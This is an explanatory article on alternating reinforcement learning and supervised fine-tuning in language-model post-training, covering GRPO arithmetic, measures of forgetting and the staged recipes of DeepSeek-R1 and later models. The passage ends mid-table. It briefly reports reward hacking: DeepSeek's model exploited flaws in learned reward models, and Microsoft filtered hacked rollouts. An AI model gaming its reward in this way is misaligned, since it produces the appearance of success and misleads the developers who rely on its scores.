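# Alternating reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in the post-training of large language models: what is kept and what is forgotten

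## The two training steps and the cycle they form

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights to make it useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability of example responses. In RL, the model produces its own responses, which are scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers often alternate between the two repeatedly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in 2025.

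Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat post-training as a distinct case of this problem, because each round of updates can erode what the model learned in earlier rounds.

### Fine-tuning on given responses

Both steps train the model's *policy*, the probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y to a prompt x. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A complete sampled response, including its reasoning and any tool calls, is called a *trajectory*.

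SFT takes a prompt with a target response and minimises the negative log-likelihood, −log π(y | x), which is the sum of −log p over the target's tokens. Suppose the current policy gives the three tokens of a short target the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01. Their natural-log losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 4.61, so the third token, which the model would rarely have written, accounts for 93 percent of the total. Corrections are therefore small when a target resembles the model's own writing and large at the tokens where its style differs. The loss has no term for wrong answers, so other responses lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

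### Reinforcement learning, with one step in numbers

RL needs no target response, only a way of scoring whatever the model writes. In mathematics and programming the scorer is often an automatic checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average, over the policy's own samples, of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model (the reference model), KL measures how far the policy has moved from that copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Policy-gradient methods climb this objective by sampling responses and multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by an *advantage*, a number that is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse.

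Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the expected reward as the average over several responses to the same prompt. If three of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each wrong one gets −0.375. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct responses and lowers that of the tokens in the five wrong ones, with a cap on how far one update can change any token's probability. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient.

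The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.484, which gives 1.29 and −0.77. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objected that this gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, and removed the division in a variant named Dr. GRPO. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the exact effect for rewards of 1 and 0. The size of the update scales with the standard deviation under the original rule and with its square under Dr. GRPO. Other things equal, a prompt with one success in eight then produces an update 68 percent as large as a prompt with three in eight under the original rule, and 47 percent as large under Dr. GRPO. On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of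 groups of eight that produce no gradient at 44 percent.

The KL penalty is optional. When a learned reward model supplies the score, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which that reward model is accurate. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based checker removes this concern. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference model. If developers keep the penalty through repeated training, its effect depends on which reference they choose. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of every iteration, so the penalty restrains drift within each iteration but not the total drift across iterations.

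### Whose responses the model learns from

Besides the advantage, the other difference between the two steps is where the responses come from. Data are *on-policy* when the model in training has just sampled them. They are *off-policy* when they come from another model, a person, or an older checkpoint (the weights saved earlier in training). *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first division of the field, ahead of the form of the loss, because it determines which situations the model practises on. On-policy data expose the mistakes the model actually makes, and off-policy data can show it behaviour that it would not yet produce.

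RL, as the term is used here, is on-policy, while SFT can use on-policy or off-policy data, or something in between. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct responses from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct responses sampled from the model as it trained. The two did about equally well at first, but the newer samples gave clearly better results later, once the policy had moved away from the starting model and the fixed responses no longer matched what it would produce.

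### Two directions of KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the result depends on the direction of the comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the two directions by where the samples come from. Forward KL averages log(target/policy) over responses sampled from the target, and reverse KL averages log(policy/target) over responses sampled from the policy. For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, of which A and B are good and C is bad.

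| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow policy | 94% | 5% | 1% | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy, which covers both good responses but also gives C a good deal of probability, while reverse KL favours the narrow policy, which gives B almost no probability but rarely produces anything the target would not.

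*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) derives the correspondence between SFT and the forward KL, and between KL-penalised RL and the reverse KL. Averaged over the target's responses, the SFT loss equals the forward KL plus a constant. For RL, the best policy under the penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the old policy, and maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to that best policy. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy is the old one with the probability of every correct response multiplied by e^(1/β) and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, so a model that was right three times in eight would become right 82 percent of the time, and its correct responses would keep their old frequencies relative to one another. Penalised RL therefore targets a reweighted version of the old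 policy, while SFT targets whatever distribution the dataset came from, which may not resemble the old policy. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good by the RL objective, and the one the model reaches depends on the path of training.

### Accuracy, coverage and variety

The simplest measure of a skill is *pass@1*, the probability that a single sampled response is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a given prompt with probability m on each sample, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − m)^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimated pass@k for k up to 100 from 200 samples per problem, because an estimate from only k samples is noisy.

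Pass@1 and pass@64 are sensitive to different losses. If m, the chance of solving a problem in one try, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, pass@1 drops by 40 points and pass@64 hardly changes. A fall from 0.01 to zero lowers pass@1 by one point but pass@64 by 47. A model can therefore improve its average pass@1 while losing the ability to solve problems that it used to solve once in a hundred tries.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Two tokens at 50 percent each give 0.69 (in natural-log units), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Entropy doesn't measure correctness, but GRPO depends on variety. A model that writes nearly the same thing eight times tends to produce groups that are all right or all wrong, and it learns nothing from those groups. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that modify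 RL to keep entropy from collapsing in this way.

### One round

A round is one RL phase followed by one SFT phase:

1. The current policy samples a group of responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A checker or reward model scores them.
3. A policy-gradient update shifts probability toward the better responses. Steps 1 to 3 repeat many times.
4. Developers collect trajectories, either from the final RL checkpoint or from the whole course of the run.
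5. They filter the trajectories. In rejection sampling they draw many responses per prompt and keep only those that pass a check, such as a correct answer.
6. They fine-tune a model on what remains, often with other data mixed in.
7. They evaluate the result on the skill that RL trained and on the skills the model had before. The next round may then start from this checkpoint.

The filter would pass three of the eight responses in the earlier example. RL used the five failures to make such responses less likely, but the SFT data would exclude them.

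Step 6 does not specify which weights the fine-tuning starts from. If it starts from the RL checkpoint, the model already has the new skill, but fine-tuning may overwrite it. If it starts from the model as it was before RL, the model has to learn the skill from the trajectories.

### Forgetting and consolidation as measurements

*Forgetting* here means a measured drop, after a later training phase, in a skill the model already had. For each training run, Chen and colleagues report the gain in accuracy on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) do much the same with six language benchmarks unrelated to the new task. They compare methods at equal performance on that task, because a method that learns little can easily forget little.

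A model that loses 15 correct answers out of 100 and gains 15 others has the same average score as before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that were right before training and wrong after. They also subtract the number expected from guessing, because a model that guessed at random both before and after training would appear to forget 25 percent of two-option questions. To track losses during a run, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, record the best success rate each prompt has reached at any checkpoint so far. The rise from the starting rate to the best rate is the attained gain, and the drop from the best rate to the present rate is the unrecovered loss. Net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss, so the average can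 rise even when the loss is large.

The SFT phase should achieve *consolidation*, meaning that one set of weights has both the new skill and the old ones. Suppose RL raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 40 to 70 percent, while its coding score falls from 60 to 55. If SFT then brings the scores to 68 and 60, it has consolidated the skills. Scores of 50 and 61 would mean that SFT had removed two thirds of the gain from RL, even though both are higher than the original model's. The checkpoint after SFT therefore has to be compared with both the model before the round and the RL checkpoint.

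### Erased, rare or hidden

A model that scores lower may still have the skill but sample the correct solution less often, in which case pass@1 falls while pass@k at a large k holds up. This matters for the next RL phase, which can only reinforce what it samples. If one response in a thousand is correct, a group of eight contains a correct response less than 1 percent of the time. Shen and colleagues describe losses that RL does not reverse for this reason. But an older checkpoint may still produce the answer. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that many correct solutions appeared during training but were missing from the final model. Drawing samples from several checkpoints instead of one raised pass@k by 4 to 19 points.

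A simpler cause of measured forgetting is answer format. Harmon and colleagues examined individual responses and found that some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number where the test required an option letter. Graders that accept only a letter count these responses as forgetting.

A model can also retain knowledge that it temporarily fails to recall. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps of training on a second. Retraining on half of the first task's data at that point restored accuracy on the other half to nearly 100 percent, and the same retraining at the end of the second task restored it to 96 percent. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that some recall can recover without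 retraining on the old data. They trained a model on invented biographies and then only on new ones. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift common to the internal representations of the old facts, and subtracting that shift reversed it. The lasting loss came from the slow decline, which altered facts individually.

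Retraining is a strong test for facts of this kind, because knowing one person's invented birthplace doesn't help predict another's. It is a weaker test for reasoning, because practice on half of the problems may teach the method again. For practical purposes, a skill counts as erased when more samples, a corrected format and brief retraining all fail to restore it.

### The open question about the SFT step

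Results conflict on how SFT affects skills gained by RL. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data generated by an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports substantial degradation when training switches from RL to SFT, and attributes it to the size of the SFT updates, which changed the weights in every layer far more than RL did. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change did not reliably predict forgetting. The shift in the policy's output distribution on the new task predicted it better.

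The loss is −log π(y | x) in both cases. The cases differ in the source of the target responses, the starting weights for SFT, the size of its updates and the other training data in the mix. The question is which of these differences determine whether the SFT step preserves a skill or erases it.

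## How rounds of RL and SFT are arranged in large models

Developers of large models arrange RL and SFT in three main layouts. In the sequential layout, a single model goes through the RL and SFT phases in order. In the parallel layout, RL trains several copies of the model, each in a different domain, and SFT then trains one model on their combined output. In the repeated layout, developers repeat the round of RL and SFT several times on the same skills, each time with new trajectories from a stronger policy. Some developers combine two of these layouts.

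### DeepSeek-R1 and the sequential layout

The recipe that made the pattern common comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It grew out of an experiment called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which the company applied GRPO directly to its pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT at all. R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general question answering. With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep the reasoning and repair the rest:

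1. R1-Zero answered thousands of prompts, and DeepSeek kept the correct, readable responses. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, the company's chat model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this "cold-start" set produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
2. RL on mathematics, code, science and logic problems turned Dev1 into Dev2. The reward came from rule-based checks, plus a bonus for reasoning in one language.
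3. Dev2 wrote several responses to each of a larger set of prompts. DeepSeek kept only the correct ones and dropped those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 samples remained.
4. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples unrelated to reasoning and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set for two to three epochs (passes through the data). This produced Dev3.
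5. A final RL phase of 1,700 steps turned Dev3 into R1. It used reasoning problems throughout and added general prompts, scored by learned reward models, in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek kept that part short because longer training on those rewards led the model to exploit their flaws.

Step 2 included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 training steps, so the penalty did not constrain Dev2 to stay close to Dev1.

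Both SFT steps start from V3-Base, as DeepSeek's own appendix states, so Dev3 had to learn Dev2's skills from the samples alone. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) instead describes the second step as continuing from the RL checkpoint.

The SFT set contained 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 general ones, such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek reused portions of DeepSeek-V3's SFT data for the non-reasoning part and added software engineering examples. DeepSeek-V3 generated a chain of reasoning before the answer for some of these tasks. The general samples are short, so they make up 22 percent of the set but only 6 percent of its tokens. Most of the reasoning text therefore came from models closely related to the one trained on it.

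### R1's scores by stage

DeepSeek published scores for each checkpoint. The table gives a selection, in percent.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (cold-start SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
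| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

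In one full round, RL on Dev1 produces Dev2, and SFT then produces Dev3. On AIME, RL added 15 points and Dev3 kept all of them. Dev3 scored 4 points higher than the model that generated its training data, but that is only about one question on a 30-question exam. Dev3 kept 7.1 of the 10.4 points that RL added on SimpleQA and 0.7 of the 6.2 points that RL added on C-Eval.

The drop in the C-Eval score probably doesn't reflect lost knowledge. The final RL phase brought the score back to 91.8, and RL on reasoning problems is unlikely to have retaught the model Chinese law or history. R1-Zero, which had no SFT, scored 92.8. C-Eval is a multiple-choice test, and the RL data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so RL may only have restored the model's habit of answering such questions in the expected way.

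The SFT step also added skills that Dev2 lacked. Scores rose by 19 points on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing, and by 6 on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek attributes these improvements to the code-engineering and non-reasoning data. The step kept the gains in mathematics but lost most of the gain on C-Eval.

The cold-start SFT transferred much less of R1-Zero's ability. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points below it on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition. DeepSeek attributes this to the small size of the cold-start set. Even the finished R1 scored below R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. Training on a few thousand rewritten responses transferred R1-Zero's way of reasoning but not all of its accuracy, while training on 600,000 Dev2 responses that were not rewritten transferred nearly all of Dev2's mathematical ability. Because the two sets differ in both size and rewriting, the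 comparison does not show how much each factor mattered.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes R1's recipe as one SFT-then-RL pipeline run twice. It finds the same structure in Alibaba's Qwen3 models: a cold start on long reasoning, RL on checkable tasks, a "fusion" stage, and then general RL.

### What happens when domains follow one another

R1 trained on all its reasoning domains together. When a single model is trained on one domain after another, training on later domains can overwrite skills learned in earlier ones. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training a model on mathematics, then search, then e-commerce customer service, then instruction following. The mathematics and instruction stages used RL alone. The search and e-commerce stages began with SFT on filtered samples, to teach the format of tool calls, and continued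 with RL. No step consolidated the skills along the way.

Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 6.5 to 25.8 percent after the mathematics stage and was still 23.3 percent after the search stage. The e-commerce stage then cut it to 6.0 percent, slightly below its starting level, and it ended at 10.2 percent. Search accuracy fell from 45.2 to 14.6 percent in the e-commerce stage, then recovered to 33.5 percent in the instruction stage without further search training. Wang and colleagues tested only one order of domains, so the losses may depend partly on which domains were trained next to each other. Parallel training avoids this risk because specialists that start from the same checkpoint cannot overwrite one another.

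### Parallel specialists merged by SFT

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026), the Chinese company StepFun used the parallel layout for a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token. All the specialists start from a shared SFT model. The main SFT training set held 870,687 samples (7.23 billion tokens) from open datasets, synthetic data and expert responses, and 36 percent of the samples were general. A second SFT stage added about 30,000 chemistry trajectories and some synthetic arithmetic. RL then produced specialists in mathematics, code, science, tool use, long-context understanding, human preference and agentic reasoning (tasks that take many steps and tool calls).

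To merge the specialists, StepFun had them answer prompts from the same distribution as the first SFT stage, which covered general tasks as well as the specialists' own domains. Rejection sampling removed undesirable responses, such as those that mixed languages or reasoned at needless length. StepFun then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining responses. The student started from the mid-trained checkpoint, which had finished a last stretch of training on long texts and synthetic reasoning data but had not gone through any SFT. StepFun considers this more stable and efficient than combining the domains directly through RL.

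RL on the merged student then raised accuracy by 3.2 points on IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics), 6.1 on an in-house programming test, 10.6 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 and 3.4 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam. These gains do not measure how close the student came to each specialist.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a larger, trillion-parameter model built from three specialists. One covers science, mathematics and competitive programming, another covers coding agents and tool use, and the third covers helpfulness and safety. Microsoft separated them so that teams could work in parallel, and the report gives little sign that the first two domains conflict. Adding science and mathematics problems to the agentic specialist's training stabilised the training and improved the model's agentic performance. The agentic tasks neither helped nor hurt its science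 scores.

The data for the consolidating SFT came from the specialists' rollouts (sampled trajectories). For science and agentic tasks, Microsoft took rollouts from several checkpoints, favouring later ones, and kept several correct responses per prompt, removing only those with degenerate reasoning. It checked the helpfulness and safety responses more strictly, using model judges and simple rules to score style, structure and known defects as well as correctness. A specialist trained by RL produced this general data, whereas R1's came largely from an older SFT set.

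| Part of the consolidation set | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| General helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Microsoft found that the balance in the number of samples mattered, and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety. It trained on the dataset for four epochs.

A light RL phase followed, to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. Microsoft found that performance on complex reasoning tasks slowly declined during this phase unless training allowed responses of the full 128,000 tokens and kept a small proportion of science and coding problems in the mix. A consolidated model therefore still needs protection during later training, even when that training is short and does not target reasoning.

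### Rounds that repeat

Microsoft also repeated the round of RL and SFT within a specialist's training, most visibly in the science run. Mostly for practical reasons, it fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on rollouts collected from RL, then resumed RL from the result. Early runs sometimes collapsed as small numerical errors accumulated, and returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse often failed because its weights were already damaged. Fine-tuning a different checkpoint on the run's rollouts preserved the progress without the damage. Microsoft also used this method to transfer progress to newer pre-trained models, change the prompt format and filter out rollouts that contained reward hacking. As the software improved, collapses became rarer, and Microsoft used SFT to recover from them less often.

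Microsoft AI also ran ablations (comparisons that change one ingredient at a time) on this SFT step. It reports the conclusions without scores:

- Around a million trajectories were enough for the new model to match its teacher. Much larger sets added little and risked narrowing the model's output, which leaves RL less to explore when it resumes.
- Trajectories with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones. Microsoft used only correct ones because it had more than enough of them.
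- Trajectories from very early checkpoints lowered performance, and RL needed many steps to make up the loss. Trajectories from the final checkpoint alone gave weaker results once RL resumed, possibly because they were less varied.
- For a fixed number of tokens, adding prompts helped more than adding trajectories per prompt, and random selection did better than picking the shortest trajectories or applying various quality rules.

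During SFT, Microsoft also used a fairly high rate of dropout, a technique that randomly disables part of the network at each step. This raised entropy and improved the RL phases that followed. However, the fine-tuned model could forget how to handle long contexts, especially when the trajectories came from runs with shorter length limits. Microsoft countered this by mixing in data from mid-training.

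The result on final checkpoints may also apply to R1, whose 600,000 reasoning samples all came from Dev2. If it does, sampling from a mixture of checkpoints would have given R1's final RL phase a better start. But most of R1's reasoning gains came before that phase, so the difference may have been small.

*HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026) describes vision-language models for robots and other physical agents, with post-training that alternates RL and SFT after a cold start on about 100,000 reasoning examples. Before each RL phase, the latest model attempts a large pool of problems several times. The developers discard the problems it always or never solves and select 50,000 of the rest, balanced across perception, prediction, interaction and planning. After RL, the model samples answers to problems from a curated pool, and the developers again discard the problems it always or never solves. A stronger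 teacher model then grades the reasoning, since a correct answer can come from an unreliable shortcut. Of about a million candidates, 300,000 go into the SFT set. The number of cycles is not reported.

Problems that the model always solves contribute no gradient in RL, so it makes sense to discard them there. They would still be useful in SFT for rehearsing skills the model already has. R1's filter kept any correct response, however easy the problem, so its SFT set could provide some of that rehearsal. *HY-Embodied-0.5* reports no comparison between the two filters.

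The successor, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), uses one round and reports that this was sufficient. After a first RL phase, the model wrote four responses to each question in a broad pool that had previously supplied only direct answers. The filters required a correct answer and sound reasoning, as judged by another model, and favoured questions on which the model's attempts agreed. About a million examples passed, and the developers combined them with the remaining direct-answer data. To avoid inheriting the RL policy's narrow output, they fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on this mixture. They then used RL to train two specialists, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and one on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and merged their weights. The graded tasks favoured short, decisive responses and the others favoured longer reasoning, so training a single policy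 would have meant a compromise between them.

The new model averages 65.6 percent over 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 percent for a small model of the previous generation. The underlying model and the training data also changed, so the difference does not show that one round is better than several.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* and Microsoft also disagree about where the SFT data should come from. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* rejects the trajectories of the RL run itself, because they mix sound and spurious reasoning and reflect a narrow distribution, and samples new ones from the trained policy. Microsoft reuses the run's trajectories and finds that sampling only from the final policy gives narrower data. Both may still be right that the data needs variety, which Microsoft gets from many checkpoints and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gets from a broader pool of questions.

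Some developers feed RL output back into SFT without a separate consolidation step. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful trajectories from preliminary RL runs to the data for the main SFT phase, which comes before the main RL phase. The preliminary runs thus improve the starting point for the main RL phase.

### What the reports leave out

Wang and colleagues complain that technical reports of this kind give few training details and rarely compare alternatives under controlled conditions. R1's scores by stage are unusually complete, but they still illustrate the problem. Between Dev2 and Dev3, DeepSeek switched to different starting weights, added general data and filtered the responses for correctness and readability. To learn which change preserved mathematical performance and which lowered the C-Eval score, a developer would have to repeat the step with only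 the reasoning samples, and again starting from Dev2.

R1's table also has no pass@k at a large k, so it cannot show whether Dev3 lost problems that Dev2 solved only rarely.

The benchmark tables for MAI-Thinking-1 cover only the finished model, not the three specialists or the merged model before its last RL phase, so a reader cannot tell how much of each specialist's skill survived the merge. Comparing it with other developers' models does not show this either. According to Wang and colleagues, GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4 consolidate by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own samples token by token, but those models also differ from MAI-Thinking-1 in pre-training, data and RL.

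## Why training on the model's own samples forgets less

When SFT and RL raise a model's score on a new task by the same amount, RL usually does less damage to the model's other skills. Three research groups reported this in 2025, but they disagree on the reason. The reason matters for the SFT phase of a round because SFT on RL trajectories could keep this protection if it comes from the responses themselves, but would lose it if it comes from something only RL does, such as training against wrong answers.

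### RL and SFT on the same tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, one task per run. The SFT targets were off-policy for mathematics, where they came from DeepSeek-R1, and for chemistry, where they came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so the team trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Under RL, scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Under SFT they fell, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with considerable forgetting. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same difference when tested on drawers. SFT on chemistry had much the same trade-off at 3,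 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues used four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run trained a model on one task: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, the targets were correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient method, and its results help to separate the explanations below.

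| Model and trained task | SFT: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 6.4 / −0.6 |
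| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

The tests of other skills include two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues report their scores on these only as part of the average drop, so the results don't show how much either method reduced safety.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven image question-answering tasks, one after another. SFT left final scores an average of 10.4 points below each task's best score, and GRPO left them 2.3 points below. The score on ScienceQA, the first task, fell from 95.2 to 76.1 percent with SFT and from 95.6 to 93.0 percent with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general test outside the sequence, the score fell from 47.5 to 30.6 percent with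 SFT but was 48.3 percent after GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 33.2 percent, so most of that loss did not come from training in sequence.

This comparison is less even than the one by Shenfeld and colleagues. The learning rate for SFT was ten times that for RL, and the model learned some of the material less well with GRPO. On PathVQA, which covers pathology images, GRPO raised the score from 21.8 to 41.3 percent, while SFT raised it to 62.2. Some of GRPO's stability may therefore come from changing the model less overall. Not every RL method protected general skills, either. Training with ReMax, a relative of GRPO, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the model reasoned before answering.

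### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Because this takes hundreds of runs, they used a small three-layer network instead of a language model. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognise items of clothing. It then trained on the digits alone, and they measured forgetting by how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different output distributions could score 100 percent, much as many different texts can answer a question correctly.

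Across about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve for both SFT and RL when plotted against KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on inputs from the new task. The curve accounted for 96 percent of the variance in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 percent for measures of weight change and 52 to 55 percent for changes in internal activations. In the language models, KL accounted for 71 percent. Measuring KL requires no data from the old tasks, so developers can track it during training.

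To check that the distance matters, not the algorithm, the team constructed SFT labels as close as possible to the starting network's predictions. Each correct digit appeared in proportion to the probability the network already gave it. The network forgot even less with SFT on these labels than with RL. The match between RL and SFT on RL-generated data, which is the most relevant result for SFT after RL, also comes from this digit experiment, not from a language model.

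### Why on-policy updates stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL training, even without a KL penalty, favours always-correct policies that are close to the starting one. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent probability to response A and 10 percent to response B, both correct, and 60 percent to wrong responses. RL samples A three times as often as B. If training preserves that ratio while removing the wrong responses, the model ends at 75 percent A and 25 percent B. Its KL divergence from the starting policy, KL(π ‖ π₀), is then −log 0.4, or 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. SFT on a dataset in which the teacher always writes B leads to a policy that is also always correct but has a divergence of −log 0.1, or 2.30.

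The proof treats policy-gradient training as two alternating steps. The first keeps the correct samples, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy. The second fits the policy to that distribution. Repeating these steps leads to the correct policy nearest to the starting one, but this result assumes almost exact fitting and a family of policies with a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack.

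Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by following the gradient through time in a simplified model. With a very small KL penalty, RL keeps the starting proportions among the solutions that survive, as in the argument above. With no penalty, it collapses onto whichever valid solution was most likely at the start. In the example, the model ends up writing only A, at a divergence of 1.20. This is still much closer to the starting model than the teacher's B is, but the variety is gone. Staying close to the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee that RL preserves variety.

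### Which part of RL protects old skills

Unlike SFT on outside data, RL may include a KL penalty, lowers the probability of wrong responses, and samples from the current policy.

The KL penalty is not the main reason for the reduced forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one, and Chen and colleagues found similar trade-offs with and without it, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, removing the penalty lowered the average final accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0 to 59.5 percent, but training became unstable and needed several restarts. When it reasoned before answering, the resulting model also lost 12.4 points on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. The penalty may still be worth keeping for stability.

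To test the push against wrong responses, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
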